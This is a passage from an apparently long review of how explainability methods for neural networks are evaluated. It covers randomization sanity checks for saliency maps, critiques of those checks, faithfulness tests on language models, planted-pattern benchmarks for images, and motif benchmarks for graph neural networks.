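To compare maps before and after, they used the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps rank the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. They calculated it both with the signs of the attributions and with absolute values, which treat evidence for and against a class alike. For the photographs, they also measured visual resemblance with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches, and by comparing the directions of the edges in the two maps.

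The second test keeps the images but shuffles their labels. Adebayo and colleagues trained the two smaller networks on the shuffled labels until they reached more than 95% accuracy on the training set. The networks could do this only by memorising which label belonged to which image, and their accuracy on new images was no better than guessing. Adebayo and colleagues then compared these networks' maps with those of networks trained on the true labels.

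| Explainer | After randomizing the weights | After training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes |
| GradCAM | Map changes | Map changes and breaks into pieces |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Signed correlation falls to about 0, but the object stays visible | Signs change, but the object stays visible |
| Guided Backpropagation | No change | Some change, but the map still highlights most of the digit |

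Guided GradCAM behaved like Guided Backpropagation when the network's weights were randomized. In a separate example, Guided Backpropagation produced virtually indistinguishable maps of a hand X-ray for a network trained to estimate children's ages from their bones and for the same network with random weights. A doctor who used such a map to check the network would have seen almost the same picture if the network had learned nothing.

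Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the gradient and GradCAM passed and that Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed. But GradCAM's result depends on the measure. By SSIM, its maps of photographs stayed about as close to the original maps as those of the two explainers that failed.

They also ran an edge detector on the same photographs. Its output looked strikingly like several of the saliency maps, especially those from Guided Backpropagation and its variants, which changed least under randomization. They warn that people may take a sharp outline of a bird as confirmation that the network recognised the bird.

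### Why the picture stays visible

Part of the explanation is simple arithmetic. A digit in MNIST is a few bright strokes on a black background, and black pixels have the value 0. Gradient times input is therefore 0 at every black pixel, whatever the gradient is. Integrated gradients with a black reference image has the same property. This invented row of six pixels crosses one stroke:

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
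|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient, trained network | 0.3 | −0.8 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.7 | −0.4 |
| Gradient, random network | −0.6 | 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Gradient times input, trained | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient times input, random | 0 | 0 | −0.4 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |

The two gradients have little in common, but both products are non-zero only at pixels 3 and 4. If the maps show absolute values, the stroke appears in both. The change in weights is visible only as flipped signs, which taking absolute values hides.

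Sundararajan and Taly (2018) made this point in *A Note about*, a reply to an earlier version of the tests. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black. When two maps share that many zeros, the rank correlation of their absolute values is about 0.98 even if the other pixels are random. Sundararajan and Taly repeated the weight test for integrated gradients on 50 digits. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to 0. When they used absolute values but only counted the non-black pixels, it levelled off at around 0.4, which is also the correlation between two random vectors after each is multiplied by the same image.

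*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), by Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, removed one of the two factors in integrated gradients, the multiplication by (x − x̄), and repeated the weight test on Inception. The maps then looked random from the third randomized layer onwards, and their SSIM with the originals was roughly half that of the usual version. On film reviews classified by BERT, both versions changed as soon as the weights did. The numbers that represent a word have no visible shape to preserve, and adding them up to get one score per word lets positive and negative values cancel.

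Whether the multiplication is a fault depends on what the map is for. If the map is meant to show how each pixel changes the output relative to a black image, a black pixel should get zero, because it makes no difference to the output of any network, trained or random. But someone who sees a digit in the map may think the network found it, when it came from the multiplication.

Guided Backpropagation doesn't multiply by the input, so its outlines need another explanation. Adebayo and colleagues offer a partial one using a tiny network that slides a single 3 × 3 filter over the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights at the nine positions that include it, counting only positions where the ReLU is active. In a uniform area the nine ReLUs are either all active or all inactive, so every pixel has the same gradient.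 Near an edge only some are active, so the gradient differs from that of the surrounding pixels. Even a filter with random weights will therefore make edges stand out. They suggest only that something similar may happen in networks with many layers.

### Did the choice of images decide the result?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the weight test can fail a good explainer. An MNIST image contains only one centred digit, so a trained network has to use the digit and a random network has nothing else to respond to. Correct maps of the two networks might then look alike. The same may be true for ImageNet photographs, which also often show one centred object.

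They express this as a causal graph with four variables: the task T, the image X, the model M and the resulting map. The image and the model both affect the map, but the task affects both the image and the model, because it determines what the images look like and what the network learns from them. In the language of causal inference, the task is a confounder, a common cause that can distort the apparent effect of the model on the map. The standard remedy is to compare the trained and random models within each task and average over the tasks. In the notation used earlier, with t for a task, the effect for an image x is:

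effect(x) = Σₜ P(T = t | X = x) · [E(fₜ, x) − E(f_random, x)]

The original test is the special case that uses only the usual task for each dataset. Yona and Greenfeld instead designed tasks where a trained network should respond to something different from what a random network responds to, and compared Guided Backpropagation with the plain gradient on them.

In their first experiment, they deleted half of the digit in about half of the MNIST images and trained a network to tell cut digits from whole ones. On a whole digit, this network's Guided Backpropagation map clearly differed from a random network's.

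In the second, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. They trained one network to classify the addition and another to classify the digit, and both reached 99% accuracy. On the same image, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the added shape for the first network and the digit for the second.

For the third, they joined pairs of small ImageNet pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon, in random order. One picture in each pair came from five classes that determined the label, and the other came from five classes that didn't affect it. They trained a network to about 77% accuracy on the pairs. Its maps highlighted only the espresso, while the maps from a random network and from a network without this extra training highlighted both pictures.

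The second and third experiments are more convincing, because an edge detector would mark both objects every time. Guided Backpropagation must get information from the network to choose the right one. However, Yona and Greenfeld present example maps without similarity scores, so they don't show how reliably it chooses the right object. They also don't address the shuffled-label test.

Their argument explains why a trained and a random network might produce similar maps for a digit, but it doesn't explain why the gradient's maps changed and Guided Backpropagation's didn't, when both methods were applied to the same digits and networks.

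### Noise passes the test

Binder, Weber and colleagues suggest a reason in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022): the gradient's maps are noisy. SSIM includes a factor of the form

(2 · cov(A, B) + C) / (var(A) + var(B) + C)

where A and B are matching patches of the two maps and C is a small constant. If the patches are unrelated, their covariance is 0 and the factor is close to 0, which counts as the best result in the weight test. An explainer that returned fresh random noise every time would therefore do extremely well. The gradients of deep ReLU networks have statistics much like noise, so some of the change that Adebayo and colleagues observed may have nothing to do with the weights. They had checked that random maps score near zero on all their measures, to make sure that a high similarity meant something. The same check implies that a low similarity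 may mean only noise.

Binder and colleagues also argue that randomizing a network from the top leaves too much of it intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the grass can't affect the output, whatever happens in the layers above. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to stay influential. By their theorem, if one group of units is at least ten times as active as another group of the same size, the chance that random weights let the weaker group contribute more is at most about 3%. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized one layer of such a network, its outputs barely changed, so an accurate map should barely have changed either.

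They then compared explainers by occlusion, replacing the regions that each map rated highest with a blurred copy and measuring how far the network's output fell. Guided Backpropagation clearly outperformed the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, which reverses the ranking from the weight test. But they didn't include an edge detector. If a network relies on the object in the picture, blurring the object's edges will lower its output, so an edge detector might also do well without using the network. The occlusion result therefore shows that Guided Backpropagation finds regions that affect the network's output, but not that it uses the network to find them.

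Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the weight test. One version averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before the maps are compared. This made the gradient's maps look much more stable under randomization and hardly affected Guided Backpropagation, as Binder's account predicts. But the largest gap between explainers shrank only a little, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another.

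Their other version replaces the comparison between maps with a measure of how much the entropy of an explainer's map rises when all the weights are random. Entropy is higher when the attributions are spread more evenly over their range of values. Guided Backpropagation now ranked above the gradient. But in some settings purely random maps ranked slightly above those of GradCAM and SmoothGrad, so this ranking is not very reliable either. Hedström and colleagues also scored each test from 0 to 1 for how consistently it responded to small and large disturbances. The original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69, and the new versions between 0.53 and 0.74.

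Hedström and colleagues count all ten explainers they tested as passing a yes-or-no test, because each changed to some degree. Adebayo and colleagues reported no change for Guided Backpropagation. A yes-or-no test needs a threshold for how much change is enough, and nobody has established one.

Recent papers still use the weight test, and they show that its result can depend heavily on the similarity measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports that one type of map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 before and after randomization, which on its own would suggest a clear failure, but that the top tenth of the pixels overlapped by only 0.109, about what chance would give. Smooth maps without negative values nearly always have a high cosine similarity, even if they highlight different places. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM, citing Binder and colleagues, and uses rank correlation and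 edge directions instead.

*FedXCrop* (2026), a paper on diagnosing crop diseases from photographs, combines the randomization test with a score for location. SmoothGrad pointed to the diseased spots more often than GradCAM did. But after only the final classifier was randomized, SmoothGrad's maps kept a rank correlation of 0.75 with the originals, against 0.39 for GradCAM's. The paper concludes that low-level image structure determines much of SmoothGrad's map and that readers should treat its location score with caution. That caution is sensible, but SmoothGrad's correlation fell to 0.26 when the whole network was randomized, while an edge detector's would have stayed at 1. SmoothGrad therefore seems to depend on what the early layers learned rather than ignoring the network.

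Nobody in this debate disputes that an explainer whose output never depends on the model can't explain it. Binder and colleagues recommend using the weight test only to detect whether there is any effect, not to rank the explainers that pass. Sarpong and Commey call both of the 2018 tests necessary but not sufficient. A program that seeded a random number generator with the network's weights and drew the output would pass both tests but explain nothing. A failure isn't conclusive either, since it may reflect the images or the similarity measure. Still, the comparison with a random network has proved useful well beyond saliency maps, including for sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite a model's activations as a few active features.

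### Words that people marked

Benchmarks for text use the words that people marked as reasons for the label instead of an object outline, and they score an explainer by the overlap between those words and its top-ranked words. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) examined whether explanations that match people's choices are also more faithful.

Basu and Chakraborty measure faithfulness by keeping the 20% of tokens (words or parts of words) that an explainer ranks highest and deleting the rest. They then calculate how much of the model's prediction remains, on a scale where an empty text gives 0 and the full text gives 1. For example, a model may be 78% confident that a film review is positive, 72% confident when it sees only "gorgeous" and "seductive", and 50% confident with no text. The two words preserve (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50), or 79%, of the prediction. Basu and Chakraborty repeat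 this with 50 random token sets of the same size. The win rate is the share of these sets that the explainer's choice beats, so an explainer that picks at random should get about 50%.

They applied this to 56 combinations of seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, four English tasks and two explainers. One explainer was the gradient, and the other used attention, the weights a language model gives to other tokens as it processes each one. The win rate was below 50% in 18 combinations. The gradient accounted for 14 of these, half of all its combinations. However, many were too close to 50% to call worse than random, and only two were below 40%.

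The result also depends on what, if anything, replaces the removed words. For Llama 3.2 on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, attention had a win rate of 86.4% when Basu and Chakraborty deleted the other tokens, but the rate fell to 42.6% when they filled the gaps with text from other examples. Deletion leaves an unnatural fragment, and the filler may contain misleading evidence, so neither figure is clearly right.

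The comparison with human judgement used three of the models on the same sentence task, for which people had marked the relevant words. Across the two explainers, the correlation between an explanation's overlap with those words and its win rate ranged from −0.018 to 0.033, so explanations that matched people's choices were no more likely to beat random words than those that didn't. This is direct evidence against using human-marked words in place of a test of faithfulness, though it comes from a single dataset, and errors in measuring the win rate would also push the correlation towards zero.

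It doesn't follow that plausible explanations are usually wrong. On a review that called a film "gorgeous, witty, seductive", the gradient picked out the word "a" for one Llama model and did worse than every random set, so that explanation was both implausible and unfaithful. But human-marked words make sense as an answer key only for a model that can do the task. GPT-2, one of the three models compared, got only 31% to 34% of answers right on the sentence task in a separate test of different prompts. With three possible answers, that is about chance, so there is little reason to expect GPT-2 to rely on the words that justify the correct one.

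## Patterns planted in images and graphs

People who mark words or draw boxes around objects can't know what a model will learn from the data. An experimenter who controls the data can instead plant a pattern that predicts the label. But if the data also contains another way to get the label right, the model may ignore the planted pattern. The pattern is a sound answer key for scoring explanations only if the model needed it to reach its accuracy.

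### Forcing a model to use the pattern

Suppose a network learns to detect cancer from X-rays taken at a general hospital and a cancer centre, and the cancer centre prints the time in the corner of its images. Because the cancer centre supplies most of the positive cases, the network may learn to look for the timestamp, or it may ignore the timestamp and learn the medical signs. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) uses this example to introduce a way of changing a dataset so that a model must use the timestamp to be accurate.

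The first step weakens the signals that are already in the data. Each image keeps its label with probability r and otherwise gets the opposite label. A model that recognises cancer perfectly will then agree with the new labels in a proportion r of cases. If r is below one half, the model does better by always giving the opposite answer. No model that relies only on the original signals can therefore have an expected accuracy above

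p* = max(r, 1 − r)

In the second step, the experimenter adds a new signal by changing part of each image according to its new label. For instance, every positive image might get a watermark and no negative image would. A model that uses the watermark can be right every time, and any model with an expected accuracy above p* must be using it.

On a finite test set, a model could also exceed p* by luck. For N test images, the chance that a model without access to the watermark reaches an accuracy of p or more is at most

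Σ C(N, n) · (p*)ⁿ · (1 − p*)^(N−n), summed from n = pN to n = N

where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n images out of N. With r = 0.8 and 200 test images, a model that ignores the watermark should get about 160 right at best. Its chance of getting 190 or more right is about one in a billion. A network that reaches 95% on such a test has almost certainly used the watermark.

With r = 0.8, however, the network may also use the medical signs, and the bound doesn't show how much the network relies on each. Zhou and colleagues therefore set r to 0.5 in most of their tests. The new labels are then unrelated to the original images, so only the watermark predicts them.

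The answer key also has to cover places where a pattern is missing. If positive images have a watermark at the top and negative images have one at the bottom, a network may classify an image as negative because the top has no watermark. An explainer that highlights the empty top edge would then be correct. Zhou and colleagues therefore count attribution as correct in any region that at least one of the manipulations could have changed.

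### How the explainers scored

Zhou and colleagues collected photographs of easily confused bird species and trained 100 image classifiers, each on one pair of species with random labels. Each dataset contained one of five manipulations: blurring the outer part of the image, darkening the middle, shifting the colours in a stripe, adding noise to a stripe, or printing a watermark. About 70% of the networks exceeded 95% accuracy. For these networks, nearly all the attribution should fall in the region the manipulation changed.

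None of the five explainers consistently came close to that. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of its attribution in the region, compared with 40% for a uniform map. The explainers were better at showing that a watermark was present than that it was absent, probably because the networks detected watermarks and defaulted to the negative class when there were none. SHAP found larger watermarks more easily than smaller ones, so it is less useful for the small artefacts that people tend to overlook.

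Some of the missing 31 points may not be errors. Accuracy depends only on which class gets the higher score, so the bird may shift a network's scores slightly without changing the class. An explainer that analyses the scores would then be correct to attribute part of them to the bird.

Pixels outside the region can also help a network interpret those inside it. To tell whether someone has darkened the middle of a photograph, it helps to know how bright the rest is. The outer pixels in this example are suppressor variables, like x2 in the two-instrument problem, so they can contribute to high performance, contrary to what Zhou and colleagues say. Of the five tests, the watermark is the least affected by this problem because a network can recognise printed text without comparing it to the rest of the image.

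In a second set of tests, Zhou and colleagues randomly assigned labels to beer reviews, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. A network with an attention layer reached over 97% accuracy, which it could do only by using these articles. Yet the articles received 8.6% of the attention, hardly more than their 7.9% share of the words.

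However, this network mixes information from the surrounding words into each word's representation before the attention layer, so attention to a noun may pass on information about the article in front of it. This makes the low figure less surprising, but it also means that attention weights don't reliably show which words matter. The weights were also unstable. In a variant where only the articles in the first half of a review predicted the label, those articles received 15.9% of the attention on average over 11 training runs, with a standard deviation of 25.7 percentage points.

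Rationale models did much better. They select some words first and then classify the review from those words alone, so the selection has to include at least one article. Nearly all selected the articles almost perfectly. In the variant with uninformative articles, however, they sometimes selected the articles even though their classifiers did not need them.

Zhou and colleagues recommend testing an explainer before relying on it. Developers would first train a model that has to use a known feature, check that the explainer finds it, and only then apply the explainer to the model they care about. A failure is a clear warning, but a success is weaker evidence because the real model may rely on something subtler than a watermark.

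### When nothing forces the model

Zhou and colleagues also examined a 2020 benchmark, led by Adebayo, in which dogs and birds appeared on backgrounds that matched the label perfectly. A network trained on these images could classify them from the background alone, and the benchmark counted the background as the correct explanation. But Zhou and colleagues found that a network trained on the same images was also highly accurate when shown only the animal, so it did not have to depend on the background.

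Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, give a smaller example of the same problem. They trained a network to distinguish two kinds of image. One had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller rectangle near the top left edge, and the other had a round object in the centre and another near the lower right edge. The answer key was designed to include both objects in each image. The network reached 100% accuracy, and it was still right every time when shown only the edge objects. When shown only the central objects, it was right half the time, which is no better than guessing, so it had learned to ignore the largest part of the key.

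The training set in this demonstration contained only two images, one for each class, so "half the time" means one image out of two. The edge objects differed in position as well as shape, which made them especially easy to tell apart. The experiment proves that a network can reach perfect accuracy without using the whole pattern, but it doesn't prove that networks trained on thousands of images often ignore half of it.

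Zhang and colleagues list the benchmark of Zhou and colleagues among those that can't guarantee what a network learns. The criticism is partly fair, because the accuracy bound shows that a network uses the watermark but not which strokes it uses. But the score doesn't depend on which strokes the explainer highlights, since an explainer that puts all its attribution on one corner of the watermark still gets 100%. The criticism applies fully to benchmarks that also penalize an explainer for leaving out parts of the pattern.

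### Setting the weights by hand

Zhang and colleagues avoid the uncertainty by choosing the network's weights, as well as the images, instead of training the network. They therefore know what it computes. Other researchers get a similar result by generating a network's weights from a written program.

Their main network identifies the most common colour among several coloured patches on a plain background. It does this by detecting certain colours and counting their pixels. The detector uses only ReLUs. For a whole number x, the expression

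I_{>i}(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1))

equals 1 if x is greater than i and 0 if it isn't. Two of these make a detector for a single number N:

I_N(x) = ReLU(I_{>N−1}(x) − I_{>N}(x))

A pixel's colour consists of three numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. To detect the orange (255, 127, 0), the network adds the outputs of three number detectors, subtracts 2 and applies another ReLU. A pixel of exactly this colour gives 1 + 1 + 1 − 2 = 1. If the blue value is 1 instead of 0, the result is 1 + 1 + 0 − 2 = 0. Later layers add up the detections for each colour, and the colour with the highest total determines the output.

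The answer key follows from this design. Every pixel in a coloured patch affects the output, and the background pixels don't. Pixels of the colour being examined count in its favour, and pixels of the other colours count against it. One version of the network has 17 layers and about 675,000 parameters, which makes it about the size of a small trained classifier.

Zhang and colleagues scored each explainer by F1, which combines the share of its attribution that falls on relevant pixels with the share of relevant pixels it covers. They required at least 0.5 to pass. They draw no strong conclusion from a pass, but argue that an explainer that fails on this network doesn't work for every network of that type.

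DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, found the relevant pixels but often got the direction of their effect wrong. It gave both positive and negative values to neighbouring pixels of similar colours, and failed when the test took the signs into account. LIME divides an image into segments and treats each as one feature, so its result depended on the program that drew the segments. It failed with one program and passed with two others.

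Integrated gradients and occlusion, which covers parts of the image and measures the change in output, passed only when their reference was the true background colour, a very dark grey with a value of 20 in all three channels. Both failed with pure black, a common default that looks almost the same. With black as the reference, the background pixels are no longer neutral, and an explainer may attribute part of the output to them. GradCAM and two other explainers that produce smooth maps were scored against a blurred version of the key. They passed for positive effects, the only ones they are designed to show.

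The hand-made detector may be unusually hard on some of these explainers because it responds only to colours within one step of its target. Integrated gradients follows a straight path from the background colour to orange, and the detector's output stays at zero for more than 99% of that path and then jumps. Trained networks usually respond more gradually. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their network doesn't fully resemble a trained one and that they tested only image networks.

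They also used the network to check tests of faithfulness that alter the input. Insertion and deletion add or remove pixels in the order of their attribution and track the output. Sensitivity-N removes random groups of pixels and compares the change in output with the attributions of those pixels. Trained networks often behave unpredictably on inputs unlike their training data, so Zhang and colleagues built a second version of the network that reacts erratically to unfamiliar colours. They then compared each test's ranking of the explainers with the ranking from the known mechanism, where a correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical:

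| Test | Network ignores unfamiliar colours | Network reacts to unfamiliar colours |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Altering the input is not always a reliable substitute for an answer key. When the altered images were unlike those the network was trained on, the insertion test's ranking was almost unrelated to the true ranking.

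### Houses in a graph

Planted patterns have been especially popular for graph neural networks. A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as atoms joined by chemical bonds or people joined by friendships. A graph neural network starts with a list of numbers for each node and updates it layer by layer. In each layer, every node receives a message from each of its neighbours, combines the messages and uses the result to update its own numbers:

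- message: m_uv = MSG(h_u, h_v)
- combination: m_u = AGG(all m_uv from neighbours v)
- update: new h_u = UPD(m_u, h_u)

Here h_u stands for the current numbers of node u. After three layers, a node's numbers can reflect everything within three steps of it. The network then uses them to classify the node, or averages them over all nodes to classify the whole graph. An explanation is usually a small subgraph of the nodes and edges that mattered most for the prediction.

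Such explanations are hard to judge by eye, so the 2019 paper that introduced GNNExplainer, the first explainer made specifically for these networks, proposed artificial graphs with planted motifs. In the best-known one, BA-Shapes, the motif is a five-node "house". Four nodes form a square, and the fifth is the roof, joined to the two upper corners. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues, 2021) describes how to make the dataset. The experimenter generates a random graph of 300 nodes, attaches 80 houses at random places and adds some random edges as noise. The network must classify each node as the top of a house, an upper corner, a bottom corner or not part of a house. For any node in a house, the answer key for the explanation is the whole house. A companion dataset, Tree-Cycles, attaches rings of six nodes to a branching tree.

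The key seems reasonable, because the house determines the label. But Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021) objected in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* that a network may be right about every label without using the motif as the key assumes. The review *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises the pitfalls they identified:

- The network may choose one class by default and look for evidence only of the other.
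- Part of the motif may be enough to identify the class.
- A trivial method, such as choosing the nearest nodes, may recover the key.
- The network may be inaccurate, or its architecture may force it to use parts of the graph outside the motif.

*DT+GNN* (2022) introduces a graph network made of decision trees that people can read. On a task where each graph contained either a house or a ring, the network learned to detect houses and classified every graph without one as containing a ring. For a graph with a ring, the answer key marks the ring as the correct explanation, although the network did not detect rings. An explainer that highlighted the ring would therefore score well while misdescribing how the network works.

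The same paper illustrates the second pitfall with a version of Tree-Cycles. The network first found nodes with exactly two neighbours, then checked whether they were next to other such nodes. This distinguished the rings from the tree, so the network never had to trace a complete ring.

### Half a house is enough

Himmelhuber and colleagues tested whether a network needs the entire house. They trained a common type of graph network on BA-Shapes and measured the entropy, or uncertainty, of its predictions with different parts of the graph available.

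| Part of the graph | Top nodes | Shoulder nodes | Bottom nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| House (the answer key) | 1.21 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Everything within the network's reach | 1.31 | 0.93 | 1.16 |
| Only the node itself | 1.25 | 1.24 | 1.24 |

The house was clearly the best of the three only for the bottom nodes. For the top nodes, it was hardly better than the node alone. They then tried smaller motifs for the left shoulder, which belongs to both the square and the triangular roof. The house led to the correct prediction in nearly all cases, but so did the square alone and the triangle alone, with similarly low entropy.

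If a model recognizes a house by its triangle alone, an explainer that correctly returned only the triangle would lose marks, because it would have found only three of the house's six edges. GNNExplainer also assigns a score to each edge, and experimenters must decide how many of the highest-scoring edges to keep. They often set this number to the size of the planted motif, which reveals part of the answer, since nobody would know that size for a real dataset.

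The choice of measure can make a poor explanation look good. GNNExplainer's AUROC for the shoulder nodes was 0.98, where random guessing scores 0.5. But most edges within the network's reach lie outside the house, so an explainer gets a high AUROC largely by ranking those edges low. The area under the precision-recall curve, which focuses on the edges ranked highest, was only 0.51.

The explanations also failed a check against the network. When Himmelhuber and colleagues gave the network only the subgraph that an explainer had selected, its prediction changed in 19% of cases for GNNExplainer and in 18% and 39% for two other explainers. For the top nodes, six-edge explanations from GNNExplainer changed the prediction 66% of the time. An explanation should at least preserve the prediction it is meant to explain, so these changes are a problem regardless of which answer key is used.

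They propose finding the key with a search. For each type of node, the experimenter tries several motifs on the trained network and keeps the one that gives the correct prediction with the lowest entropy. The key then depends on the network, so it is model-based. It can still miss anything that isn't among the candidate motifs.

### A second rule in three datasets

A network may also solve the task by a rule unrelated to the motif's shape. In *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024) found that the average number of edges per node alone separated the two classes perfectly in three of the four benchmark datasets they examined.

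One of these datasets contains 25-node graphs with either a house or a ring of five nodes. A house has six edges and a ring has five, so every graph with a house has 26 edges in total and every graph with a ring has 25. Each edge joins two nodes, so the average number of edges per node is 2 × 26/25 = 2.08 with a house and 2 × 25/25 = 2 with a ring. A network could get every answer right by counting edges, without distinguishing a house from any other shape.

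Two other datasets have the same flaw. In one, the network must tell graphs with a 3 × 3 grid from graphs without one. In the other, it must tell graphs with both a grid and a house from graphs with only one of them. The fourth dataset, where the classes depend on the colour of the house, has no such shortcut because the averages for the two classes overlap.

Fontanesi and colleagues trained three kinds of graph network on each dataset, all of which reached 100% accuracy. GIN and GC are convolutional, with separate weights for each layer. GESN is recursive, repeating the same kind of update, and leaves its message-passing weights at their random starting values. The researchers then made a second answer key from the nodes with more than three edges, because these raise the average, and scored explanations against both keys.

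The table gives the AUROC of CAM, which splits a network's output into a contribution from each node. The first number in each cell is for the motif key and the second is for the new key.

| Dataset | GESN | GIN | GC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid or no grid | 0.81, 1.00 | 0.95, 0.82 | 1.00, 0.73 |
| House or ring | 0.77, 1.00 | 0.91, 0.81 | 0.84, 0.97 |
| Grid and house, or only one | 0.70, 1.00 | 0.90, 0.85 | 0.95, 0.90 |

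CAM gets a mediocre score on GESN with the original key but a perfect score on all three datasets with the new one. This suggests that GESN relied on well-connected nodes and that CAM correctly identified them. Fontanesi and colleagues conclude that GESN learned the edge rule, while GIN and GC learned the motifs.

The evidence is strong for GESN, because integrated gradients also scored between 0.99 and 1 with the new key. It is weaker for the other two networks. On the house-or-ring dataset, both explainers scored higher for GC with the new key than with the motif key. For GIN, integrated gradients scored 1 with the new key on the two datasets with grids, while CAM scored higher with the motif key. Fontanesi and colleagues attribute this to how gradients behave when the nodes carry no information of their own.

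As with Apicella and colleagues' comparison of models, the evidence is partly circular because it comes from explainers. A direct experiment could avoid this by adding one edge to a ring graph, far from the ring. A network that counts edges should then switch its answer to "house", while a network that recognises shapes shouldn't. Adding such an edge to every ring graph before training would also repair the dataset, since both classes would then have 26 edges. But experimenters can only remove shortcuts they know about, and the one in these datasets went unnoticed through years of use.

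### Scoring well without the network

The remaining pitfall is that a method can recover some keys without the network. For a node in a house, the key is the house around it, so a method that picks nearby nodes will find much of the key. PageRank, which scores nodes by how well connected they are, is one baseline that doesn't use the model. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, the comparison *GraphFramEx* (2022) found that simple baselines such as PageRank almost always beat the more sophisticated explainers on the early artificial datasets. Like the edge detectors, PageRank would give the same explanation for any network trained on the same graph.

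An explainer that does receive the network can behave similarly. *Towards Faithful and Consistent Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes an experiment with two networks, one trained on clean data and the other on data with a deliberate bias, which offered a way to predict the label besides the motif. A good explainer should have exposed the bias in the second network. But PGExplainer, which learns to select important edges, produced much the same explanations for both networks, and they still matched the motifs closely. If the second network relied on the bias, PGExplainer scored well against the motifs because it missed that. The experiment doesn't force the network to use the bias, however, so the explanations may be partly accurate.

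Agarwal and colleagues designed ShapeGGen, a generator of artificial graphs, to avoid the pitfalls Faber and colleagues had identified. It connects many small subgraphs, each built around a motif such as a house, and a node's label depends on how many motifs touch its immediate neighbourhood. The answer key is the set of motif nodes within the network's reach.

That answer key still comes from the data. In the standard version, each node also carries 11 numbers, four of which the generator correlates with the label. A network can therefore predict the label at least partly from these numbers, without recognising a house. Zhou and colleagues would have removed the correlation between the old signals and the label before relying on the planted one, but ShapeGGen gives the network both at once.

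On this dataset, Agarwal and colleagues scored eight explainers by the Jaccard index, which is the number of nodes in both the explanation and the key divided by the number in either. SubgraphX, which searches for important subgraphs, scored highest, at 0.32. Random choices scored 0.15, slightly ahead of integrated gradients and PGMExplainer and well ahead of GNNExplainer, which scored 0.10. On MUTAG, a set of real molecules, random choices averaged higher than five of the eight explainers, though most of the differences were small.

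Scores below random are a case of the blame problem, since the key can't show whether the explainer or the network departed from it.

### Do motif scores agree with interventions?

Planted motifs still have a good argument in their favour: if they rank explainers in the same order as tests on the network itself, it matters less that the key isn't exactly right. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations*, provide the main evidence for this. They scored explainers by two interventions on the trained network:

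- Sufficiency is the share of explanations that preserve the prediction when the network sees only the selected subgraph.
- Necessity is the share of explanations whose removal from the graph changes the prediction.

They combined the two into one score in the same way that F1 combines precision and recall. Then they compared it with an ordinary F1 score for the match between each explanation and the planted motif. On BA-Shapes, for example, the results were:

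| Explainer | Match with the house | Sufficiency and necessity |
|---|---|---|
| CF² | 66.6% | 72.1% |
| Gem | 64.2% | 56.5% |
| GNNExplainer | 60.1% | 55.9% |
| CF-GNNExplainer | 56.8% | 53.2% |

The explainers ranked in the same order on both scores for this dataset, for Tree-Cycles and for a set of molecules, so the rank correlation was 1 on all three. When Tan and colleagues measured the match by accuracy instead of F1, the correlation stayed at 1 on Tree-Cycles but fell to 0.79 on the other two.

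This is evidence that the motif key is useful, since four explainers can be ranked in 24 different orders and a perfect match on three datasets is unlikely to be luck. But the comparison included only four explainers and no baseline that ignores the network, such as PageRank. CF² is also Tan and colleagues' own explainer and searches directly for subgraphs that are sufficient and necessary, so its first place on the intervention score is unsurprising. Its first place on the motif score is more informative.

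The molecules also came from a filtered dataset. The original MUTAG data contain 4,337 molecules, and the task is to predict which ones cause genetic mutations. Tan and colleagues kept only the mutagenic molecules that contain a benzene ring with NO₂ attached and the non-mutagenic molecules that don't. This left 2,301 molecules in which that structure predicted the label perfectly. They discarded 1,953 mutagenic molecules without the structure, so a network trained on the full dataset would need to learn other signs as well.

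Researchers even disagree about the chemistry behind the key. Agarwal and colleagues also accept NH₂ groups as a correct explanation for MUTAG. Tan and colleagues reject them, because NH₂ needs a kind of biological activation to have its full effect and the experiments behind the dataset didn't include that activation. An explainer that highlights NH₂ could therefore be scored right under one key and wrong under the other, regardless of which group the network uses.

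Agarwal and colleagues' results allow a broader comparison, with eight explainers. They also measured unfaithfulness, by keeping only the quarter of the graph that each explainer ranked highest and calculating how far the network's prediction moved. If we rank the explainers by both of their published averages, the agreement between the two rankings varies enormously:

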